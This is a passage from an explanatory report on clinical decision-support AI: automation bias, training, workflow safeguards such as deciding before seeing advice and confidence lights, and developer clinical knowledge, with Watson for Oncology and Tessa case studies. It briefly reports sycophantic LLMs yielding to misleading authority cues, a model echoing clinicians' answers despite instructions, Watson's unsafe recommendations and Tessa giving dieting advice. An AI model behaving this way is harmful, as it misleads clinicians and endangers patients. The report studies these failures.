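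An experiment with beginners points the other way. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, taught medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In their first study, they randomly assigned participants to receive AI input during training, during the practice cases that followed, during both or during neither. The AI showed a probability of cancer and six features of the scan that supported it. The table gives each group's accuracy and the change in its precision and recall compared with the group that had no AI. Precision is the share of scans called cancer that really showed cancer, and recall is the share of cancers that participants found.

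| AI in training | AI in practice | Accuracy | Change in precision | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% | – | – |
| Yes | No | 71% | +5 points | −5 points |
| No | Yes | 75% | +15 points | −9 points |
| Yes | Yes | 81% | +16 points | +5 points |

Participants who had AI only in training worked on the practice cases without it, but still did slightly better than the group that never had AI because they raised fewer false alarms. Their recall fell, meaning they missed more cancers. The evidence for that fall was weak, as was the evidence that recall rose in the group that had AI throughout. It is therefore unclear whether training with AI made beginners safer.

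The second study gives stronger evidence that people can learn from AI. One group had AI input for only the first 15 of 30 practice cases. On the last 15, its accuracy and recall were both 10 percentage points higher than those of participants who had never had AI. Another group saw the AI's probabilities during training but not the supporting features, and reached 82% accuracy unaided, about five points above the participants without AI.

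He and colleagues also found that participants who had AI only in practice rejected its wrong predictions 67% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had also trained with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Training with AI made the novices more willing to accept its correct predictions but did not noticeably change how often they rejected its wrong ones.

The two sets of results can both be true. The endoscopists were already skilled, and the software may have taken over part of their searching. The novices had little skill to lose and could learn from the AI's mostly correct examples. He and colleagues think the novices learned because they still had to weigh the features and probabilities and reach a diagnosis themselves, unlike someone copying an LLM's answer. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they studied only one AI system over a short period.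 Their results are still evidence against the claim that beginners who use AI will necessarily fail to learn, but they do not show what happens to a resident who receives a complete treatment plan for every patient.

### Where the views part

Few educators hold only one of these views. Kelly and colleagues include simulation in their plan for AI literacy, and Hayes wants students to learn how developers train models and why performance drops when the data change. Educators disagree about what to prioritise when teaching time is short.

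One disagreement is over whether general knowledge comes to mind when a doctor makes a decision. Advocates of literacy expect a doctor who has learned that software can carry over old data to check the date beside Mrs Hale's weight. Advocates of rehearsal doubt that the doctor will check it unless she has done so many times before. But practice with one kind of error may not help with another. A learner who has caught ten old weights in a simulator may still fail to notice that nobody has asked about ibuprofen.

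The views also differ on when students should start using AI. Kelly and colleagues would have students work with AI outputs before their clinical placements begin. Liu and colleagues would let students criticise AI answers at that stage, but would not let them rely on AI for clinical work until they had learned to reason through a case themselves. The results of He and colleagues make a complete ban on AI in early training hard to defend, but they do not show that students can skip working through cases unaided, because every participant still had to make the diagnosis.

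The difference between the three approaches is clearest in assessment. An examiner who values AI literacy might ask why an alert that was often right in intensive care is usually wrong on a general ward. One who favours rehearsal would hide an outdated weight in a chart and watch whether the clinician notices. One worried about deskilling would take the software away and ask for the dose. Mrs Hale's doctor could pass the written question and still sign the order. She could also calculate the right dose in an examination but skip the calculation on a busy afternoon because the software had already offered an answer.

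A hospital should divide training time partly according to the tools it uses. If its dose software draws on the patient record, prescribers will gain most from practising checks on the data. If doctors ask an LLM open questions, more of the time should go to pharmacology. If the hospital buys a risk score from elsewhere, someone must be able to compare the patients in the validation study with the hospital's own, but that could be one well-trained colleague rather than every doctor on the ward.

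Hunton and colleagues recommend elements of all three approaches but warn against relying mainly on clinicians to monitor themselves. The training has to work when a doctor is tired, short of time and unsure of the answer, which is when she is most likely to ask the AI.

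## The case for changing the workflow rather than relying on training

Some researchers and clinicians think health services should change the software and the steps around it so that checking becomes part of making the decision, rather than depend on a tired doctor remembering her training. If the dose software had prompted for Mrs Hale's current weight before showing a dose, the outcome would have depended much less on her doctor's vigilance.

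### Why training may not be enough

Checking takes time and usually finds nothing, because most recommendations are right. Suppose 95 of every 100 proposed doses are correct and a proper check takes two minutes. A doctor who checks all 100 spends 200 minutes finding five errors, or 40 minutes per error. If she stops checking, she saves the time at once and may never hear about the errors she missed. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats reliance on AI as a similar trade-off between effort and benefit. Liu and colleagues report that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

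Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

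Training in AI does not remove the bias either. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians who had received 20 hours of AI-literacy training. Patel, who writes the newsletter *AI-Rx*, concludes from the trial that the solution is better system design instead of better education. The trial does not support so strong a conclusion, because it had no untrained group for comparison.

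### Devices that prompt a check

Several of the proposed devices are cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick, habitual response to make the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to safety-critical fields such as medicine and aviation, and gives checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" as examples.

The doctor first decides Mrs Hale's apixaban dose on her own, which requires her to recall the conditions for the lower dose. The software withholds its advice until she has saved her answer, because seeing its dose first could pull her estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring. If she enters 2.5 mg and the software then proposes 5 mg, she has a reason to find out why they differ.

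However, the doctor and the software may agree because they have made the same mistake. If she takes the 68 kg weight from the record, she will also arrive at 5 mg, and the match will reassure her. The form should therefore ask for a newly measured weight.

Without default acceptance, the software no longer presents a ready-made order for the doctor to sign. It might leave the dose blank, or show both doses with the conditions for each and require the doctor to choose. RheumNow's *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making?* (2025) reports a trial suggesting that such layout details affect treatment choices. In the trial, 402 American primary care physicians decided whether to keep a current plan, such as prescribing an opioid for back pain, or switch to an alternative. A better option was chosen by 44% when the record system displayed one suitable alternative, and by 62% when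 it displayed two or more. All the alternatives were appropriate, so the trial does not show whether a choice of doses would help doctors reject a wrong one.

A confidence signal is a number or colour that shows how likely a recommendation is to be right. It is meant to help doctors spend their limited checking time on the cases that need it most.

For high-risk orders, such as drugs that slow clotting, the software can require doctors to give a reason. It should require one for accepting advice as well as overriding it, because accepting will be easier if doctors have to justify only their overrides. The software should also ask for the patient's weight that day, since a doctor can type "clinically appropriate" without looking at the patient.

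A second reviewer, often a pharmacist, can catch what the prescriber missed. If the doctor misses 40% of wrong doses and the pharmacist misses 40% of those that remain, only 16% reach patients. This assumes they miss errors for unrelated reasons. Mrs Hale's pharmacist saw the same outdated weight as her doctor, so the review added little protection. It would have added more if the pharmacist had asked for a new weight or seen Mrs Hale in person.

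Support for requiring clinicians to give reasons, and for having pharmacists review AI advice, rests mainly on this kind of argument. Researchers have done more to test having clinicians make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, and showing them confidence signals, citations and explanations.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and Malaya, 2021) compared three cognitive forcing designs with two simpler designs that only explained the AI's advice. Among its 199 participants, the forcing designs significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. On average, they helped people with a high "need for cognition", or motivation to think hard, more than others. But, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* points out, the forcing designs also made people less likely to rely on correct advice.

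Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing devices failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition. The people most likely to accept advice without thinking may therefore also benefit least from these devices.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, had a more encouraging result. Participants who judged a classroom scenario before seeing the AI's recommendation were less likely to copy a misleading one. Judging first helped mainly when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that an initial judgement gives people a standard to compare the advice with, although they acknowledge other possible explanations.

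#### A trial of AI as first or second opinion

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared consulting AI before and after answering a case. The 70 American clinicians, nearly all in internal medicine, used a customised version of GPT-4 on up to six written cases in an hour. The first-opinion group saw the AI's possible diagnoses and next steps before giving their own. The second-opinion group answered using conventional resources such as Google and PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and decided whether to revise those answers. The system could also show the clinician's and the AI's views side by side, with comments on each diagnosis.

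Clinicians scored 85% on average with AI as the first opinion and 82% with AI as the second, compared with 75% using conventional resources alone. The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's initial answers, as no separate group worked without AI throughout. Part of the rise from 75% to 82% may therefore come from looking at the case a second time.

The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

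The AI alone scored 87%, so on average clinicians gained by moving towards its answers. This may explain why the results look like evidence against making clinicians decide first. An independent first decision should help most when the AI is wrong, but the researchers did not plant errors to test that. In the second-opinion group, the advice sometimes did harm. Clinicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12.

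The AI was also less independent when it answered after the clinician. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of second-opinion cases, compared with 3% of first-opinion cases. The clinician's answers sometimes influenced the model even though it had instructions to disregard them. To avoid this, the software could generate the AI's answer from the case alone and hide it until the clinician had saved their own.

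Patients may also prefer doctors to decide first. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people were averse to a doctor using diagnostic AI, but not if she looked at its output only after making her own assessment. The participants were responding to written scenarios, and the order had less effect on their willingness to follow the doctor's advice.

### Confidence signals

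*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a confidence signal in a randomised trial with 72 physicians. A nudge changes how choices appear to steer people without removing any option. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted, clinically important errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to anchor their expectations, and a coloured light with an accuracy rating for each case.

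According to the registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to set the light's colour. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's test accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's test accuracy is 90% and the three ratings are 95%, 90% and 70%, the average is 85% and the light is red. A standard safety warning stays on the screen even when the light is green.

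Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Qazi and colleagues report that the treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval excludes zero, but the benefit could be very small or large. The score covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps, so it was not a count of errors caught. The physicians also saw the accuracy figure and the light together, so the overall result cannot show which of them helped.

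#### When the signal is wrong

The overall result also does not show what physicians do when the light is wrong. A green light beside a wrong recommendation gives a doctor a reason not to check it, and a red light beside a correct one may lead her to reject it. Averaging three models' ratings can reduce the effect of a mistake that only one model makes, but it cannot correct a mistake they share. If all three are given 68 kg as Mrs Hale's weight, all three may rate 5 mg as correct with high confidence. In the trial, moreover, GPT-5.1 helped rate recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1.

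Whether a warning signal helps depends on how many errors it flags and on how clinicians handle the cases it doesn't flag. Suppose a doctor notices half of all wrong recommendations without a signal. With one, she catches every error in the flagged cases but approves the others without reading them. She now catches more errors than before only if the signal flags more than half of them. If it flags a third, she misses two-thirds of the errors instead of half, even though she feels better protected.

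Some evidence suggests that a model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* found that when a prompt included a misleading cue from an apparent authority, the models' average confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Maximin Lange, a researcher interviewed by Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), describes models giving the same confidence score to a patient from an unfamiliar context as to a textbook case. Clinicians most need a warning when the prompt is misleading or the patient's context is unfamiliar to the model.

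Hospitals could base the signal on the system's past results instead of its stated confidence. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a controlled study in which 272 participants received information about an AI's performance in one of five forms. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, which casts some doubt on the accuracy figure in the Lahore trial. Showing how the AI had performed on similar earlier cases did help, especially when the AI was wrong but confident.

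The choice of similar cases would matter for Mrs Hale. Comparing her with other patients recorded as weighing 68 kg would repeat the original error. Comparing her with patients whose last recorded weight was over a year old might show that the proposed dose was often wrong and prompt the doctor to weigh her.

### Citations

LLMs can cite sources so that clinicians can verify their answers. Chanda and colleagues studied how 46 physicians from 21 countries used such citations. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions alone, then saw the answers from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook before an LLM replies. The physicians rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answers.

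With CORA, participants' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. Both kinds of change were related to how they judged the citations. The table shows how often they adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) and how often they kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice (RSR).

| | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
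|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| RSR | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

When physicians thought that a citation supported a wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The study had already required them to commit to a first decision and judge every source, so these two steps did not prevent the errors.

The physicians had good reason to pay attention to citations. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most raters judged that at least one citation supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But a passage can be genuine and relevant without showing that the answer is correct. Suppose the software proposes 5 mg for Mrs Hale and cites the sentence in the label that gives 5 mg as the usual dose. Her doctor will see that the drug, illness and dose all match, and may feel that she has checked the order, although the sentence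 does not show that the usual dose suits a woman of 82 who weighs 57 kg.

The figures show an association, but they do not prove that the citations caused the physicians to change their minds, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign good and bad citations. Physicians who already favoured CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously, and some wrong answers may have been more plausible regardless of their sources. The RSR figures are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.2% to 52.6% when a citation seemed supportive. The researchers suggest testing systems that distinguish sources that prove the answer from those that only match its subject, and that require an explicit check before a clinician changes her answer.

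### Explanations

By 2021, Buçinca and Malaya had reported that explanations, which software designers had hoped would help people spot bad advice, did not appear to reduce overreliance and might even increase it. In the 2022 work on costs and benefits, which covered five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone, according to *AI Watchdog*. By this reasoning, "5 mg, because age is the only condition met; weight 68 kg, recorded two years ago" is a useful explanation because the doctor can see at once what to check. A page of fluent prose about stroke prevention gives her more to read without making the check easier.

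Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested three formats for GPT-4's advice with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The last column of the table gives the share of final diagnoses that matched the AI's when both its diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. For the list, it counts matches with the first diagnosis.

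| Format | AI's own accuracy | Gain over no AI | Matched a wrong AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% for the first, 80% for any | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. Their figures give limited support for this, because radiologists who saw the reasoning matched the AI's wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, which would have raised the scores of anyone who followed it. Radiologists who saw the reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the AI was right. That advantage was no longer significant when the researchers compared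 only the cases in which all three formats of AI output were right or all three were wrong, but this comparison left out many of the cases where AI support made the most difference.

Radiologists agreed with wrong advice most often when they saw the list of possible diagnoses. This result is more worrying because doctors use such lists to keep an open mind. Some of those radiologists might have made the same mistake unaided, so the rate does not measure how many the AI misled.

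*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a study of nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, who used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning. Polished but wrong answers were much less persuasive to people with more clinical training, but still had some effect. DHInsights reports that the researchers also tested example images of similar skin conditions and predictions without explanations, and found that explanations could do more harm than good in some situations.

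### Objections to relying on the workflow

A common objection to adding steps is that they take time. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on measures against anchoring, takes its title from this objection. Everett and colleagues found no significant overall difference in time between clinicians who decided first and those who saw the AI first. When they excluded the six participants who had departed from the instructions, clinicians who decided first took 92 seconds longer per case. Over 20 patients, that would add about half an hour to a doctor's day. These were difficult diagnostic cases, and entering a dose of apixaban should take much less time. Still, if a hospital adds such steps without allowing time for them, it can expect staff to look for ways around them.

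Supporters reply that the software could ask for a first decision only when a drug has a narrow margin of safety or an important measurement is old, and skip this step for routine orders such as paracetamol. This reduces the burden, but someone has to decide which orders count as high-risk, and errors in other orders will go through fewer checks.

Alert fatigue is a related problem because a new safeguard is often another interruption. Gemma Altinger, who led the trial of treatment alternatives, warns in the RheumNow report that doctors receive more and more alerts during consultations, and that alerts based on outdated evidence could do more harm than good. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious disease care, cites a study in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall.

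Hospitals often track how many alerts their prescribers override, but a high rate could mean either that prescribers are ignoring real hazards or that they are correctly dismissing bad alerts. To tell the difference, someone has to review a sample of the overridden alerts and find out what happened to the patients. Hospitals could then switch off the alerts that almost never improve a decision, so that prescribers give the rest more attention.

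Prompts can also become routine. A doctor who has to give a reason 30 times a day will soon have a standard phrase ready, and one who must enter a first dose may type anything to reveal the AI's answer. Making the prompts harder to dismiss has drawbacks too, because the forcing devices that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* also warns that too much disruption can worsen performance. A hospital can look for signs of routine use, such as identical reasons or first decisions entered within a second or two. It should also test the devices over months, because a 75-minute session like the one in Lahore cannot show whether doctors still look at a coloured light after seeing it a thousand times.

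A safeguard may even increase trust in the AI. In *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026) note that measures against misplaced reliance have had mixed results. Some seem to make the problem worse by implying that the AI suits the user's task better than it does. A row of orange and green lights could have this effect if doctors took it as proof that someone had already checked the advice.

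Clinicians still need training when the workflow changes, because they have to learn to use the devices. A doctor needs to know that green means the models agree, not that anyone has verified Mrs Hale's weight. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, a facilitator demonstrated the procedure live and stayed available to help, yet six of the 43 clinicians in the second-opinion group did not follow it in every case. Some pasted in the case without their own answers.

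All the physicians in the Lahore trial had been trained to use LLMs before it began, and the registered entry criteria required at least 10 hours of instruction. The benefit of the nudge therefore came on top of training, and the trial did not test whether the nudge would work for untrained physicians.

Clinicians may learn to use such devices best by practising with them. Wang found that participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the system any better. Wang suggests that people learn when to rely on AI more through exposure than through explanation. A hospital could let prescribers practise on past cases using its own confidence light, including some cases where the light was green but the dose was wrong.

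## The case for training AI experts in clinical practice

The software that proposed Mrs Hale's dose used a weight recorded two years earlier because its developers had set no limit on how old a weight could be. Training her doctor, or adding a prompt to the doctor's screen, deals with that error after the software has made it. Advocates of clinical training for developers want to prevent such errors by teaching developers enough about wards and clinics to foresee them.

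Their argument depends on the fact that a model can work as designed and still give bad advice, because someone chose the wrong problem, data or target (the quantity the model learns to predict). The program that selected patients for extra care by predicting their spending had the wrong target. A developer who knew how unequally patients receive care might have questioned spending as a measure of illness before the program was built.

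A developer's correction also protects more patients than a prescriber's. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 proposed doses are wrong because of an old weight, and prescribers catch 60% of them. Twenty wrong doses still reach patients, and prescribers face another 50 in the next 1,000. If the developer blocks the software from calculating a dose from a weight more than a month old, it will no longer propose most of those wrong doses. But the rule means more work for nurses, and a developer who has never seen a busy ward cannot judge whether nurses will weigh the patient or retype the old number.

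### What a developer needs to learn

Staff write records to look after patients, and often to bill for them, so the records usually need a lot of work before a model can use them. MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, spent more than three years and $60 million trying to build a treatment adviser with IBM's Watson software before shelving it. Lynda Chin, who led the project, told the news site STAT that "teaching a machine to read a record is a lot harder than anyone thought", and described the acronyms, shorthand and human errors that her team had to work through. Scientific American republished STAT's investigation as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

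Developers also need to know why information is missing. Doctors tend to order a creatinine test when they are worried about a patient's kidneys, so patients with a recent result may be sicker than those without one. Weights can be missing because the frailest patients cannot stand on a scale. If a developer drops every patient without a recent weight, the data will exclude many of the patients most likely to need the lower dose of apixaban. If the developer fills the gaps with an average weight, such as 75 kg, the software will treat a 57 kg woman with no recorded weight as well above the 60 kg cut-off. Both are common ways to clean data, and neither produces an error message.

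A past prescription shows what a doctor did, which may not have been right. Mrs Hale's order for 5 mg is now in her record with a doctor's signature and a pharmacist's approval. A developer who treats signed orders as correct answers will train the next model to repeat the mistake. With antibiotics, a whole hospital may make the same mistake routinely. *Implementation of artificial intelligence-based decision support systems for antibiotic prescribing in hospitals* (Tokgöz, Albrecht and Dockweiler, 2025) describes overuse and misuse as one of the main causes of antibiotic resistance, so a model that imitates past prescribing could preserve the habits it was supposed to change. Outcomes are an imperfect guide too, because most patients on too much apixaban do not bleed and some on the right dose do.

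A treatment that suits the disease may not suit the patient. She may have a condition that makes it unsafe for her (a contraindication), be too frail for it, or not want it. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of software that recommends cancer treatment. When one guideline-based tool disagreed with specialist teams about breast cancer, the teams' reasons included other illnesses, particular features of the tumour and a place in a clinical trial. *Impact of multidisciplinary tumor meetings on clinical outcomes*, a review of breast cancer care, found that patient preference was the most often cited reason for giving a different treatment from the one the team had recommended, followed by other illnesses.

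A dose calculator has no field for most of this. Mrs Hale might always take her morning tablet but often forget the evening one. A once-daily drug could then protect her better than a correctly calculated dose of apixaban, which is taken twice a day. A developer who knew how common such problems are could have the software show an alternative, or at least ask whether the patient can manage two doses a day.

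Developers need to know who will act on their system's advice. In *Implementation of a Clinical Decision Support System for Antimicrobial Prescribing*, Peiffer-Smadja, Descousse and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 health professionals about Antibioclic Afrique, an antibiotic adviser that clinicians from France and five African countries had developed. Most said that it should serve more than physicians in academic hospitals, because nurses, midwives and general practitioners prescribe most of the antibiotics in rural West Africa. Many prescribers in the region also have limited access to microbiology laboratories, so they may be unable to follow advice to change the antibiotic once a laboratory has identified the microbe.

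How the software should present a recommendation also depends on how much time the clinician has. A doctor treating sepsis in an emergency department needs the drug and first dose at the top of the screen, with any allergy warning beside them. A pharmacist reviewing the next day's orders can read a longer explanation. If a developer tests the software only with people who have time to read everything, the developer won't learn what a hurried prescriber will miss.

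Finally, developers need to know which errors are dangerous. Waldock, Gilchrist and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through ‘Ask Eolas’ (language model)*, tested an antibiotic adviser and counted a prescription as inaccurate if it departed from the hospital's guideline in any way, even by giving 9 days of treatment instead of 10. This is a reasonable way to test whether a tool helps people follow a guideline. But a developer who used the same score to choose between two models could pick the more dangerous one. A safer comparison weights each error by the harm it could do:

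Total harm = sum of (number of errors of each kind × harm from one such error)

Suppose model A makes six errors in 100 prescriptions, each a course that is one day too short. Model B makes three errors in 100. Two are short courses, and the third is penicillin for a patient with a severe allergy to it. If a short course scores 1 for harm and the penicillin scores 100, A's total is 6 and B's is 102, even though B is right more often. These scores are invented, and choosing real ones requires clinical judgement.

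### Case study: Watson for Oncology

IBM sold Watson for Oncology to hospitals as software that recommended cancer treatments for individual patients. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, trained it. The software showed the recommended treatment in green, alternatives in orange and those not recommended in red. IBM said in 2018 that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products (Fortune, 2018). IBM has since discontinued Watson for Oncology (Advisory Board, 2021).

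STAT obtained internal IBM presentations from 2017 that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations by Watson. In one example, reported in Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), the system recommended a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. The drug's label carries a prominent warning against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that the unsafe recommendations arose while IBM was testing the system and did not go to actual patients. Fortune reports that no patients were harmed.

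KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* quotes STAT's summary of presentations that largely attributed the errors to how IBM's engineers and the hospital's doctors had trained Watson. According to the presentations, the training relied on too few cases, and engineers had compiled those cases instead of drawing them from real patients.

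Clinicians helped IBM build Watson. STAT's reporters sat in on a session about bladder cancer where three oncologists and five IBM engineers had to decide what Watson should recommend when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The radiation oncologist said that there was little evidence for any option and that she did not know whether a treatment without evidence should appear in green, but the group still had to choose the colours.

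Watson therefore learned from the preferences of doctors at one hospital rather than from their patients' outcomes. One of its lead trainers, Andrew Seidman, defended this by arguing that vast experience is the next best thing to randomised trials. The hospital used invented cases because standards of care change quickly and old records may teach outdated treatment. That is a fair objection to copying past prescriptions, but invented cases leave the model dependent on a few doctors' opinions. A green label also does not show users whether a recommendation rests on a trial or an opinion.

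Some of Watson's difficulties came from a lack of knowledge about other hospitals. Doctors at a Danish hospital agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases, and the hospital dropped the project. A Taiwanese cancer centre often gave lower doses than Watson recommended, to limit side effects. In South Korea, researchers found that national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. IBM replied that hospitals could customise the system for local practice, drug availability and cost.

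Later studies found the same variation. Wu and colleagues identified 26 studies of Watson for Oncology, in which its agreement with doctors ranged from 23.2% to 95.8%. Agreement was generally lower for older patients, for advanced disease and where patients had limited access to the recommended treatments. For example, *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* compared Watson's advice with the treatment of 165 lung cancer patients in China. The two differed in 44 cases, and in 28 of these the patient had received a drug that China had approved but the United States had not. Counting similar drugs as matches would raise agreement from 73% to 90%.

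*Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Real Clinical Practice* compared Watson's recommendations with the treatment given to 246 women in China with cervical cancer. Watson matched the treatment given to 25 of 29 patients aged 45 or under (86%), but the published totals imply that it matched only 20 of 52 patients over 65 (38%). Likely reasons for the gap include frailty and other illnesses, although the doctors may also have undertreated some older women. Agreement studies cannot settle this because they measure only whether the software and the doctors chose the same treatment, not whether either choice was right.

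A specialist who disagrees with the software has a reason to look at the case again. A hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to a manager at the company that part-owned the hospital. He considered this a success because the patients would otherwise have seen generalists with little cancer training, and he may well have been right. But a team cannot rely on oncologists to catch the software's errors in a hospital that has none.

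Watson for Oncology is therefore weak evidence that engineers need to learn medicine, and somewhat stronger evidence that a development team needs to know the places where doctors will use its product. The team could not learn from one New York hospital what Korean insurance would cover. Other causes of the system's problems, such as IBM's decision to sell it before any independent study had tested it, had little to do with clinical context. The recommendation for the bleeding patient comes closest to an error that a clinically trained engineer might have prevented, by making the system check every proposed drug against its label warnings. STAT's reports do not establish why the system did not do this.

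### Ways to bring clinical knowledge into development

Existing and proposed arrangements differ in how much time they take and whom they train. Some teach engineers about patients, while others teach clinicians about software and rely on them to pass their knowledge on.

| Arrangement | Who learns | Commitment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward shadowing or clinical immersion | Engineers | Days to weeks | Shows one department's habits, and rare errors may not occur |
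| Joint doctoral programme | Engineers | Several years | Trains few people |
| Clinical AI fellowship | Mainly clinicians | Often a year, part-time | Engineers learn only through colleagues |
| NHS specialist clinician | Clinicians | A permanent role | Helps only if developers consult them |
| Clinical safety officer | Clinicians | Required for health software in England | May see a decision only after engineers have made it |

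An engineer shadowing a ward pharmacist could see how staff copy an old weight into a new form, how often someone interrupts a prescriber, and which alerts people close without reading. Biomedical engineering courses in the United States offer longer placements, called clinical immersion, where students observe a department and look for problems that a new device might solve. Someone building a dose calculator would learn more from following a few orders from the first measurement to the patient taking the drug.

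Joint doctorates provide much more clinical training. In the Harvard-MIT programme in health sciences and technology, engineering students take medical courses and gain clinical experience in hospitals alongside their research. Clinical AI fellowships usually train clinicians in AI instead. In one based at Guy's and St Thomas', a hospital trust in London, clinicians spend part of their week on an AI project while they continue to treat patients.

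In 2022, the NHS AI Lab and Health Education England, the body then responsible for training NHS staff, proposed a more permanent link between clinicians and data scientists. *Clinicians and AI use* (Smith, Downer and Ives, 2023) describes it as a new role for "digital and AI specialist clinicians", who would work with data scientists and clinical teams, promote safety and make sure that products help patients. The proposal is part of a wider plan that divides the workforce into shapers, drivers, creators (who build AI systems), embedders (who put them into service) and users. The full document, *Developing Healthcare Workers’ Confidence in AI*, has a separate appendix on advanced education for each group. In its foreword, Health Education England also calls for flexible pathways that combine clinical and technical training.

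Smith and colleagues object that a new specialist would only move the problem. Professional regulators would still have to decide what counts as appropriate reliance on AI, and other clinicians would need to know when they can or should consult the specialist. Likewise, if nobody has to ask the specialist how the software should handle old weights, its developers may never use her knowledge.

In England, two NHS safety standards make one kind of clinical involvement compulsory. DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health software to have a clinical safety officer, and DCB0160 requires the same of organisations that use it. The officer, a registered clinician trained in managing clinical risk, oversees a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm a patient, how severe and likely each harm is, and what the organisation has done about it. For Mrs Hale's software, one entry might list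 an outdated weight as the hazard, bleeding as the harm, and a requirement to enter a new weight as the control. The officer reviews whether the remaining risk is acceptable before the software goes into use.

Teams need this kind of review after launch too. *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment* (Maas, Franssen and colleagues, 2025) describes Tessa, a chatbot designed to help prevent eating disorders. The original version followed fixed rules and had shown promise in a randomised trial. When a company later ran it on the website of an American eating disorders charity, someone mistakenly left a generative AI feature switched on, and Tessa began to give dieting advice and encourage weight loss. Anyone who had treated eating disorders would have seen that the feature changed the treatment, though to an engineer it might have looked like an improvement in conversation.

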